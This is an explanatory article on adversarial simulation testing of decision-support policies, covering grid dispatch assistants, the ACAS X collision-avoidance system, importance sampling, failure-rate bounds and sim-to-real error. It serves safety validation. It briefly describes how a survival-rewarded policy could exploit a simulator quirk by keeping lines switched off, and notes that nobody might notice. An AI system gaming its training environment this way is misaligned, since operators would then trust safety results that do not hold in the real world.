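# Adversarial Testing in Simulation of Decision-Support Policies Before Deployment

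## Decision-support policies, simulators and adversarial tests

Adversarial testing in simulation is a way to find an automated system's weak points before anyone relies on it. Testers run the system in a computer model of its surroundings and search, usually with an algorithm, for conditions that make it fail. Engineers have tested driving software, aircraft collision avoidance, ship navigation and power-grid control this way. Some of these systems act by themselves, while *decision-support systems* recommend actions to a person, such as a pilot, grid dispatcher or network defender, who may accept, query or reject them. A decision-support system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it recommends. The policy is often a neural network trained in the same kind of simulator that the testers use.

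Power grids are a good example. A transmission line that carries too much current overheats, and if the overload lasts, the line disconnects and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. A dispatcher in the control room can relieve the line by paying power stations to change their output, or by opening and closing switches to reroute the current. Switching is cheap because the circuit breakers are already there (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*), but the number of options makes it difficult. Even a 14-substation grid used in research allows 405 switching actions, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026).

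Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, describe how an assistant would fit into a grid dispatcher's work. The dispatcher checks the grid every five minutes. When a line is heading for overload, the assistant recommends a remedy, such as opening a particular line, and displays the predicted effect and a confidence figure. The dispatcher then accepts the recommendation, asks for an explanation, or uses the usual calculation tools to look for a better remedy.

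### How a policy comes out of a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a common method for producing such a policy. It needs a simulator that advances in steps. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) define the relevant concepts in the standard way in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. The *state* is the complete condition of the simulated world at one step, and the *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the policy, possibly with errors. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) use a simulated power grid in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. The policy observes the load on every line, the switch settings, and a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour, among other things. The state also includes a timetable of surprise line outages, which the simulator draws at the start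 and the policy never observes.

An *action* is what the policy outputs at that step. On the grid this may be a switching operation, a change in a generator's output, or nothing at all. The simulator then computes the next state and issues a *reward*, a number that scores the step. An *episode* is one run, from a starting situation until time runs out or the grid collapses. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode:

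G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

When episodes have no natural end, the usual choice is a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Training typically starts from a nearly random policy. The algorithm runs episodes, compares the returns that followed different actions, and adjusts the network's weights to make the better actions more probable in similar situations. After many rounds the policy usually improves, but it may still perform poorly. Zetto and colleagues compared several policies on the 14-substation grid, where an episode lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step. One standard algorithm produced a policy that kept the grid running for 89 steps on average, compared with 847 steps when no action was taken. The choice of reward also matters. The best method in the study reached 7,937 steps with a reward for survival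 alone, but only 4,484 with a composite reward that balanced several objectives.

All this happens in a simulator because a half-trained policy causes one blackout after another, and no grid company would let it train on a grid that serves customers. Training in real time would also take too long. The best policy in that comparison needed some 40 million training steps, or about 380 years at five minutes per step. Once trained, a policy gives its answer quickly, whereas Krame Kadurha and colleagues note that the optimisation problems in established methods can be hard to solve repeatedly while a line is overloading.

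However, a policy's performance in a simulator may depend on features of the simulator that the real world lacks. The same authors openly describe an example in their own hand-designed controller, which completed 189 of 208 test scenarios in a 2026 competition. The program that generates surprise outages cancels an attack on a region if any line on its target list there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one of those lines switched off in each region. This would not stop a real storm or saboteur. The designers exploited the quirk knowingly, but a learning algorithm rewarded for survival would benefit from the same trick, and nobody might notice.

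Developers usually report an average over episodes, which can hide rare disasters. The best policy of Zetto and colleagues survived 98.43% of the steps on average, but the standard deviation across scenarios was 515 steps, far too large for every run to have ended close to the finish. Under the simplifying assumption that every run either finished or broke off at one fixed point, the two figures imply that about 6 runs in 100 collapsed, each more than a week early.

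### Three testing tasks

Testers therefore search for failures directly. They need a *safety property*, a precise statement of what must never happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives one for aircraft: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Testers also need a list of *disturbances*, the things they may vary in the simulated world, such as the weather, an equipment fault or another aircraft's manoeuvre. If x is the whole sequence of disturbances in an episode, f(x) is the resulting history of states with the policy and simulator held fixed, and ψ is the set of histories that respect the safety property, then a failure is any x for which f(x) lies outside ψ. The survey distinguishes three things a tester may want to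 know about such failures.

*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

A single counterexample proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the search may have missed one. Only formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every case, could rule out failure, and such proofs are hard to complete for large systems.

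*Most-likely failure analysis* needs a *disturbance model* p(x), which assigns a probability to each sequence on the basis of data or expert judgement. The tester looks for the failure to which the model gives the highest probability:

arg max p(x) such that f(x) ∉ ψ

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often an episode ends in failure when disturbances follow the model:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

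Here 1{…} equals 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average under p(x). With a finite list of disturbances, P_fail is the sum of p(x) over the failing cases.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. An assistant advises on one evening peak, and for now the dispatcher follows every recommendation. Three things can go wrong independently: a line trips (probability 0.01), the output of a wind farm drops suddenly (0.10), or a generator fails (0.02). That makes eight possible evenings, few enough to simulate them all.

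| What goes wrong | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87318 | safe |
| Wind drop | 0.09702 | safe |
| Generator failure | 0.01782 | safe |
| Line trip | 0.00882 | safe |
| Wind drop and generator failure | 0.00198 | safe |
| Line trip and wind drop | 0.00098 | failure |
| Line trip and generator failure | 0.00018 | failure |
| All three | 0.00002 | failure |

A falsification run succeeds if it finds the line trip with the generator failure, even though that combination occurs on only 18 evenings in 100,000. The most likely failure is the line trip with the wind drop, at 0.00098. The wind drop with the generator failure is twice as likely, but the policy handles it. The failure probability is 0.00098 + 0.00018 + 0.00002 = 0.00118, or about one evening in 850. The policy therefore succeeds on 99.88% of evenings, and a tester who simulated 100 random evenings would have an 89%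 chance of seeing no failure.

The probabilities may be inaccurate because they treat the line trip and the wind drop as independent. They are unlikely to be, since a storm can both bring down a line and force wind turbines to shut down. If the line is five times as likely to trip during a wind drop, the same three combinations still fail, so the counterexamples remain valid, but the failure probability rises to about 0.0052, more than four times the earlier figure. The accuracy of a failure probability therefore depends on the disturbance model, which falsification does not need.

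Real tests can't include every case. If the same eight combinations could occur at each of the twelve five-minute steps in an hour, there would be 8¹² sequences, about 69 billion. Failures of a safety-critical system also tend to be rare, which makes the search slow, and varied, which makes it hard to capture them all, according to *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that falsification methods usually reach only a limited part of the failure space. The counterexamples they find are therefore a poor guide to how often a system fails.

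### Three kinds of adversary

Researchers use the word "disturbance" broadly. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the field, *black box safety validation*, applies it to sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather. Knowing where the tester interferes is more useful than this broad label for interpreting a test result, because different points of interference represent different hazards.

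In the simplest test of the toy example, the line actually trips. This is a disturbance in the world, and it happens by chance, through storms, worn equipment or demand that nobody forecast. Assigning probabilities to these events makes sense because grid companies keep records of outages.

Alternatively, the line stays in service, but the policy receives a reading of zero for it. This is an *observation perturbation*, a change to the policy's input that leaves the true state unchanged. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. At step t the true state is s_t, but the adversary gives the policy a false observation o_t. The policy selects its action based on o_t, and the simulator then computes the next state from that action and the true s_t, so the false reading can do harm only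 by causing a bad action.

The hazard in this case is faulty or falsified data, and each needs a different test. Tjhay and colleagues simulate faults by blanking or distorting measurements at random, for half an hour on average. They simulate an intruder by computing distortions of up to 10% that push the assistant away from its preferred action. The 10% limit comes from earlier work, which found that the grid's own data checks miss errors up to that size.

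Finally, somebody may open the line on purpose. Testers can represent hostile actors with a *learned opponent*, a second policy trained to make the tested policy fail by acting in the same environment. The disturbance model doesn't describe such deliberate actions. In the toy example, failure requires a line trip and at least one of the other two events, and the chance of at least one of those is 0.118. On evenings when at least one of them occurs, the line trips by chance one time in a hundred, but a saboteur who can open it at will does so every time. This raises the failure probability a hundredfold, from 0.00118 to 0.118, with no change in the policy.

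How a tester builds an adversary doesn't always show which hazard it represents. Sitorus and colleagues train an agent to steer several ships into the path of a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The agent is a learned opponent in form, but the ships represent ordinary traffic, so its reward discourages abrupt changes of course. One of Tjhay and colleagues' adversaries uses reinforcement learning to time its false readings, but it is still an observation perturbation because it never acts on the grid itself.

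### Fixed or retrained, open or closed

An adversarial test leaves the policy unchanged. In *adversarial training*, engineers use the same tools to train or retrain the policy on the cases that the adversary has found, which changes its weights. Tjhay and colleagues note that their perturbation methods could be used in training, but they apply them to a finished assistant. It is useful to check whether a result comes from testing or training, because a policy that withstands the adversary it trained against may still fail against a new one.

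Tests also differ in how much of the system the tester can see. A *black-box test* uses only the system's inputs and outputs, while a *white-box test* also uses its internals, such as the weights of the network. A tester who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows which way to shift each input to change the output most. Bissey and colleagues build their attacks this way. A tester without the weights can estimate the gradient. Tjhay and colleagues nudge one input up by 0.01 and then down by 0.01, record the difference in the score that the policy gives to its preferred action, and divide by 0.02. This takes two queries per input and works only if the system reveals its scores. An assistant that displays only the recommended action would give the tester less information.

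Black-box tests apply more widely. Suppliers often want to keep their designs secret, so ship simulator components can arrive as compiled code, and Sitorus and colleagues developed their method for such simulators. Corso and colleagues argue that a very large network may as well be a black box even when its weights are available, since formal analysis of the weights works only for small networks. Testers of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots, found failures while controlling little more than the simulator's random seed.

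### Advising a person instead of acting

The toy example assumed that the dispatcher follows every recommendation, but grid operators don't plan to work that way. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US grid operator PJM, rules out autonomous operation and adds that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

With a person in between, the thing to test is the pair. A bad recommendation does no harm if the dispatcher rejects it, and a good one does no good. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, put this into a formula. Let π_alg be the recommended policy, π_base the person's own usual practice, and θ the adherence level, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the person follows the advice. The policy that takes effect is then

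π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that such a mixture can perform arbitrarily worse than either policy alone, even when deviations are rare.

A dispatcher who follows only some of an assistant's recommendations can do worse than one with no assistant, because the recommendations build on each other. Suppose the assistant's plan for an overload is to open a line, then shift generation five minutes later to suit the new layout. The full plan never fails, the dispatcher's usual practice fails 1% of the time, and opening the line without shifting generation always causes a collapse. If the dispatcher follows each recommendation with probability 0.9, the probability of opening the line but not shifting generation is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The overall failure rate is therefore about 9%, nine times the rate without the assistant. Even if the dispatcher follows each recommendation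 with probability 0.99, the failure rate is 1%, no better than having no assistant. A simulation in which every recommendation was followed would show no failures, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet urge developers to check performance at different adherence levels before deployment.

Overriding a decision-support tool can also help. In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for newer products, probably because the tool had little sales history for them and the merchants knew more.

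A single θ can't capture that pattern. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible description, P(a | r, x), the probability that the person carries out action a after recommendation r in situation x (the letter stood for disturbances above). Safety depends on how compliance varies with the situation. A dispatcher provides a great deal of protection by rejecting exactly the bad recommendations, but little by rejecting one in ten at random. Corrupted data may make the bad ones hard to spot. Bissey and colleagues warn that perturbed observations can lead a policy to harmful decisions "with high confidence", in which case the confidence figure on the screen would make the dispatcher more likely to trust a harmful recommendation.

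Much then depends on what the operator sees. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues that operators must be able to audit a learned controller's recommendations. Some tools present several options instead of a single recommendation. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) discuss GridOptions, which they describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the decision to the dispatcher. This complicates testing, because a person, or a model of one, must choose an action before the simulator can compute the next state.

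## What simulated runs can prove about a policy's failure rate

A tester can estimate a policy's failure probability by drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model, running one episode for each draw and counting the failures. If the policy is good, the count will often be zero. A count of zero limits how large the failure probability can plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

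### Clean runs and the 3/n bound

Suppose that each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n episodes all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Medicine uses the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

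A thousand clean episodes therefore put the failure probability below 0.003. The policy in the invented grid example, which fails on 0.118% of evenings, has a 31% chance of completing a thousand episodes without a failure. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, a tester needs 300 million clean episodes. At one second each, these take nine and a half years on one processor, or three and a half days on a thousand. If one episode fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474 million episodes in all.

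Testing against the same target on a road is far more expensive. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, and conclude that it would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident in the car. Even that would be weak evidence, because a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a crash.

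Some published bounds are much looser than 3/n. For a test without failures, Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, 2 exp(−2np²). It requires about 1.8 million clean episodes to show that p is below 0.001, where 3/n requires 3,000. Hoeffding's inequality is a general result that doesn't take into account that outcomes vary little when failures are rare.

The 95% refers to the test procedure. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of n-episode tests would finish without a failure. The bound also requires that the episodes are independent, the disturbances come from the disturbance model, and the policy stays the same. The 8,064 steps of a four-week grid episode count as one trial because each step affects the next. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software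 updates and changing environments can break the assumption of a constant failure rate. When engineers find a failure and retrain the policy, the count of failure-free episodes goes back to zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer episodes because it makes failures more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. The tester draws disturbances from a *proposal distribution* q(x) instead of the disturbance model p(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

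P_fail = Σ p(x) · 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}

The right-hand side is an average under q, so the tester can estimate it from N episodes drawn from q:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of the episode. If the test makes a disturbance a hundred times as common as it is in the disturbance model, each failure under that disturbance counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals P_fail, provided q(x) is above zero for every failing case that can occur under p(x). Otherwise, the test never samples some of those cases, and the estimate is too low on average.

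In the grid example, three of the eight possible evenings end in failure. Suppose one tester runs a balanced test, in which the line trip, the wind drop and the generator failure each have a probability of 0.5. A second tester, who has found only the failure that combines the line trip with the generator failure, runs a narrow test that also gives those two events a probability of 0.5 each but reduces the probability of the wind drop to 0.001.

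| Failing evening | p | Balanced q | Weight | Narrow q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line trip and wind drop | 0.00098 | 0.125 | 0.00784 | 0.00025 | 3.92 |
| Line trip and generator failure | 0.00018 | 0.125 | 0.00144 | 0.24975 | 0.00072 |
| All three | 0.00002 | 0.125 | 0.00016 | 0.00025 | 0.08 |

The weighted sum of the q values is 0.00118 for both tests, so both are unbiased. After 1,000 episodes, the balanced test's standard error is about 0.00008, or 7% of the true value. Random testing would need about 180 times as many episodes to be as precise.

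The narrow test usually gives an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. In 61% of tests with 1,000 episodes, no failure with a wind drop appears. The estimate is then about 0.00018, with a calculated standard error of 0.00001, while the true value is more than six times as high. In 22% of tests, the line trip with the wind drop appears, and a single occurrence raises the estimate to about 0.0041, three and a half times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a tester normally runs only one.

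Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen in general. In their example, the disturbance X follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, but the tester centres the proposal distribution on γ. The estimate then settles near the probability that X ≥ γ, leaving out the other failure region, and the measured error stays small. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true failure probability is about 0.0014, but the estimate settles near 0.00003, about 44 times too low.

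Corso and colleagues point out that very large weights are a warning sign, but a tester sees only the weights of episodes that came up. A better safeguard is a bound that allows for the largest weight any episode could have had. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* extends one such bound, the empirical Bernstein bound, to weighted samples. In the narrow test, an evening with only a wind drop would have a weight of 388 if it failed, and the tester can't assume that such an evening is safe. With that weight, the standard form of the bound gives an upper limit above 1 after 1,000 episodes, so it doesn't rule out any failure rate.

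The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. Every episode would then have a weight of exactly P_fail, so one episode would be enough to determine it. Testers can't build this proposal without knowing P_fail, so practical methods approximate it. Uesato and colleagues do this with a network that learns to predict failures. The approximation must cover every important way of failing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient estimation therefore often needs a proposal with several peaks.

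Importance sampling is harder with long episodes because an episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps, so small differences multiply. If every ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the weights after 100 steps can range from about 0.00003 to 13,800. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, report that existing methods scale poorly to long episodes. They let the proposal depend on the current state, and their estimates on four sequential systems were more accurate than those of the methods they tested against.

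A tester can limit the damage from a bad proposal by drawing half the episodes from the disturbance model, so that no weight can exceed 2. Uesato and colleagues instead suggest running a random test alongside the weighted one and using the random test's estimate if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes. Neither precaution helps much when the missed failures are too rare for random testing to find.

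Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, and possibly some safe cases, then estimate the probability that a case falls inside it. Their guarantee assumes that if a disturbance causes a failure, any more extreme one does too. This is plausible for many physical overloads, but a neural network may handle a severe disturbance correctly and a milder one badly.

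### Finding a failure and not finding one

When testers only want a counterexample, a search algorithm can use the result of each episode to choose the next. If it finds a failure, testers can replay the episode to confirm, without statistics, that the policy fails in the simulator. The failure may still be an artefact of the simulator.

If an adversarial search algorithm runs a million episodes and finds no failures, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the algorithm chose each episode based on earlier results. It may have spent most of those episodes on minor variations of one unpromising scenario. The result is some evidence against the kinds of failure this algorithm finds easily, but the strength of that evidence is hard to quantify.

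Only an exhaustive search proves that there are no failures. This works if the list of disturbances is finite and the simulator always gives the same result for the same disturbances. A computer that ran a thousand episodes per second would take about 2.2 years to test all 8¹² possible sequences for the hour of grid operation. If the simulator also makes random choices that the tester can't control, one run per sequence isn't enough.

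When disturbances vary continuously, testers cannot try every one, so they measure how well their tests cover the possibilities. One measure is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no test. A failure region smaller than that ball can go unnoticed. Keeping the gaps between tests small is feasible with few variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables but 10²⁴ for twelve.

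*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates the failure probability of a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach. The researchers used the estimate to supplement the evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their method fits a statistical model to the tested points to predict where the detector fails between them, so the estimate depends on that model as well as on the simulator.

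Zhao and colleagues point out that even when a test suite achieves 100% coverage by some criterion, the probability of a crash in a random scenario remains unknown. Faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

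### Why an attack's success rate is not a failure rate

Adversarial tests often report how frequently an attack succeeds, but this figure depends on how hard the attacker searches and is not the chance of failure in use. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. With random starting poses, it took about 110,000 episodes on average to see a fall. An adversary that compared 1,000 random poses and tried the one with the highest predicted risk needed about 173 episodes. It needed 33 when it compared 10,000 poses and 11 when it compared 100,000. All four episode counts are medians over five trained agents. Extra searching thus raised the attack's success rate per episode from about 0.6% to 9%, while the humanoid and its chance of falling from a random pose stayed the same.

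In the grid example, an attack that always combines the line trip with the generator failure succeeds every time, although the failure probability is 0.00118. To turn attack success into a failure rate, the tester must know how often the attack's conditions occur. Importance sampling weights supply that information for natural disturbances, but there is usually no disturbance model to supply it for deliberate attacks. The simulator can't show how often a saboteur would be active. If a saboteur who could open the line at will were active every evening, the failure probability would rise a hundredfold. If the saboteur were active on one evening in 10,000, it would rise by only about 0.000012.

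A low success rate can mislead in the other direction, since a weak attack may miss failures that happen quite often in normal use.

### Formal verification

Formal verification covers infinitely many cases without running them one by one. It works on many neural networks because each of their units outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. When the set of units that output zero is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check.

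Suppose a tiny network recommends action on a line whenever the score s(x) is positive, where x is the load as a fraction of the line's limit:

s(x) = max(0, x − 0.9) − 2 · max(0, x − 1.1)

An engineer wants to prove that the network recommends action at every load from 1.0 to 1.25. Up to 1.1, the second term is zero, so s(x) = x − 0.9, which is at least 0.1. Above 1.1, s(x) = 1.3 − x, which is at least 0.05. Together, these calculations prove the property for every load in the range. If the range extended to 1.4, the same analysis would produce a counterexample, such as x = 1.35, where the score is −0.05.

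Katz and colleagues applied this idea in 2017 to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the variant of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consisted of 45 networks with 300 such units each. A typical property they tried to prove was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, far too many to list, but their solver could rule out large groups at once. It proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others.

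Such a proof needs no disturbance model and leaves no chance of a missed case. It assumes that the engineers have chosen the right property, that real inputs stay within the stated range and that the network in the aircraft calculates as the mathematical model does. It also assumes that the inputs are accurate, so a false sensor reading can still produce bad advice. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also need an accurate model of how both aircraft move and how quickly the pilot responds.

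### How simulator error limits every result

All the failure rates so far are rates in the simulator. How well they apply to the real world depends on how closely the simulator matches it, and small simulator errors at each step can add up over an episode.

Let d be the largest *total variation distance* between the simulated and the real next state, over all situations. For a given situation, this distance is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any set of next states. Imagine running the simulator and the real system side by side from the same start, with their random draws linked so that they agree as often as possible. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − d, so they agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᴴ. One can fail while the other succeeds only if they have separated. Therefore

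|P_real − P_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ ≤ H · d

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the key step by tracking how much the two distributions of states overlap. They also show, with a two-state example, that the corresponding bound on expected reward can't be improved. The same kind of example works for failures. If a simulated grid never collapses but the real one collapses with probability d at each step, their probabilities of collapsing within H steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ.

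With H = 100 and d = 0.0001, the possible error is just under 0.01. A policy that fails in one in a million simulated episodes could therefore fail in almost one in a hundred real ones, nearly ten thousand times as often. With the same d, the possible error over the 8,064 steps of a four-week grid episode is 0.55. Running more simulated episodes would not reduce either error.

This is a worst case, because many simulator errors don't affect safety or make the simulator harsher than reality. But it can occur, as in the grid example, where making the line five times as likely to trip during a wind drop changes the distribution of evenings by d = 0.004 and raises the failure probability by the same amount, the maximum for H = 1.

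For the possible error over 100 steps to be as low as one in a million, d would have to be 0.00000001. Real data can hardly establish a value that small. By the 3/n rule, ruling out an unmodelled event with that probability takes 300 million real observations, even in a single situation. A single grid that produces one observation every five minutes would need almost 2,900 years to collect them.

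A different assumption gives a more useful bound. Suppose that no failing trajectory (the full history of states in an episode) is more than C times as probable in reality as in the simulator. The identity behind importance sampling, with the simulator in the role of q, then gives

P_real = Σ P_sim(τ) · [P_real(τ)/P_sim(τ)] · 1{τ fails} ≤ C · P_sim

where τ is a trajectory and P_sim on the right is the simulated failure probability. If C is 10, a simulated rate of one in a million means a real rate of at most one in 100,000. After n clean random episodes in the simulator, the 95% upper bound on the real rate is about 3C/n. The bound scales with the simulated rate, so improving the policy in the simulator also improves the guarantee.

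However, C is difficult to justify. If the ratio can reach 1.01 at each step, C is 2.7 after 100 steps, but if it can reach 1.1, C is about 13,800. A failure that can happen in reality but never in the simulator makes C infinite. Engineers can handle such cases separately. If trajectories that violate the assumption have a total real probability of at most ε, then P_real ≤ C · P_sim + ε. For a one-in-a-million target, ε must be below one in a million. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that in practice neither the real distribution nor the exact simulated one is explicitly known, so both C and ε depend partly on judgement. Measured differences between simulators and real operation can inform that judgement.

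### Guarantees that use real trials

Some recent methods avoid the problem by using simulation to plan the analysis and only real outcomes as evidence. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes one such method as a series of bets. To test the claim that the real failure rate is μ, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each real trial before seeing its outcome. If the claim is true, wealth doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester rejects the claim if it does. The tester uses the simulators to choose the bets, so poor simulators increase the number of real trials needed but don't invalidate the conclusion. In the paper's experiments, the resulting intervals for the failure rate were about 52% narrower than those of the comparison methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

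Ruling out rare failures still takes many real trials. In Chen and Weng's formula, a trial without a failure can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). For the wealth to reach 20 without a failure, (1 − μ)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which is the 3/n bound again. Even with a perfect simulator, this takes at least about 3/μ real trials without a failure.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses importance sampling to assess a new policy before it has acted in the real world. The method weights each record of real operation under an older, safe policy by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The real system behaves the same way under both policies, so its behaviour cancels out of the weights, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. An inaccurate simulator may still produce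 worse candidate policies, which take more real data to approve.

The weights must have a known upper limit, and the number of records needed grows with that limit. The older policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. For a new grid assistant, the natural source of records is the dispatchers' past decisions. To calculate the weights, the grid company would need to know how likely its dispatchers were to choose each action in each situation. It would probably have to estimate those probabilities, which adds an error that the guarantee doesn't cover.

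## Experiments that search simulations for rare failures

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for judging such searches because testers applied them to a real advisory system that had already been run through millions of random simulations. Since 1993, large aircraft have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed its designated successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

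### ACAS X and its predecessor

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they wrote a probabilistic model of how an encounter between aircraft unfolds and assigned penalties to near collisions and unnecessary alerts. Before the system flew, a computer worked backwards from the end of the encounter, a technique called dynamic programming, to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Like a policy trained in a simulator, ACAS X gives advice that is optimal for its model but may be worse in encounters that differ from the model.

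Both systems issue *resolution advisories*, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. An advisory might tell the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, the system can strengthen the advice to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. The versions discussed here give only vertical advice. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't tell both pilots to climb or both to descend.

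*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists the results of large simulation studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. On three sets of simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were 17%, 20% and 54% less frequent with ACAS X than with TCAS. In the largest set, with 75 million encounters, the rate was 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts, which matters because pilots may stop trusting a system that alerts too often. In September 2018 the US avionics standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard.

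These averages don't explain how the remaining near collisions come about. The FAA's validation team therefore also searched for them directly.

### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for a policy's most likely failure. It keeps the policy fixed while a second algorithm chooses the disturbances as its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy chooses actions and the simulator supplies the disturbances. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, and Sitorus and colleagues still use the same formulation in their 2026 work on ships.

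The simulated encounter advances in one-second steps for up to 50 seconds. The disturbances are the pilots' choices of speed, climb rate and turn rate. While an advisory is in force, the pilot's climb rate follows it, but the algorithm still controls speed and turns. A statistical model built from US radar data gives the probability density of each choice.

The search algorithm receives a reward at every step:

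- log p(x_t | s_t) while the encounter is still running, where x_t is the disturbance and s_t the state
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision
- −d if it ends safely, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point

The return of a failing episode is therefore

G = R_E + Σ log p(x_t | s_t)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the failing episode with the highest return is also the most probable. Suppose two failing episodes each have three disturbances, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 in the second. The logarithms add up to −6.9 and −6.0, so the second episode scores higher. It is also more probable overall, at 0.0025 against 0.001, even though it contains the least likely single disturbance.

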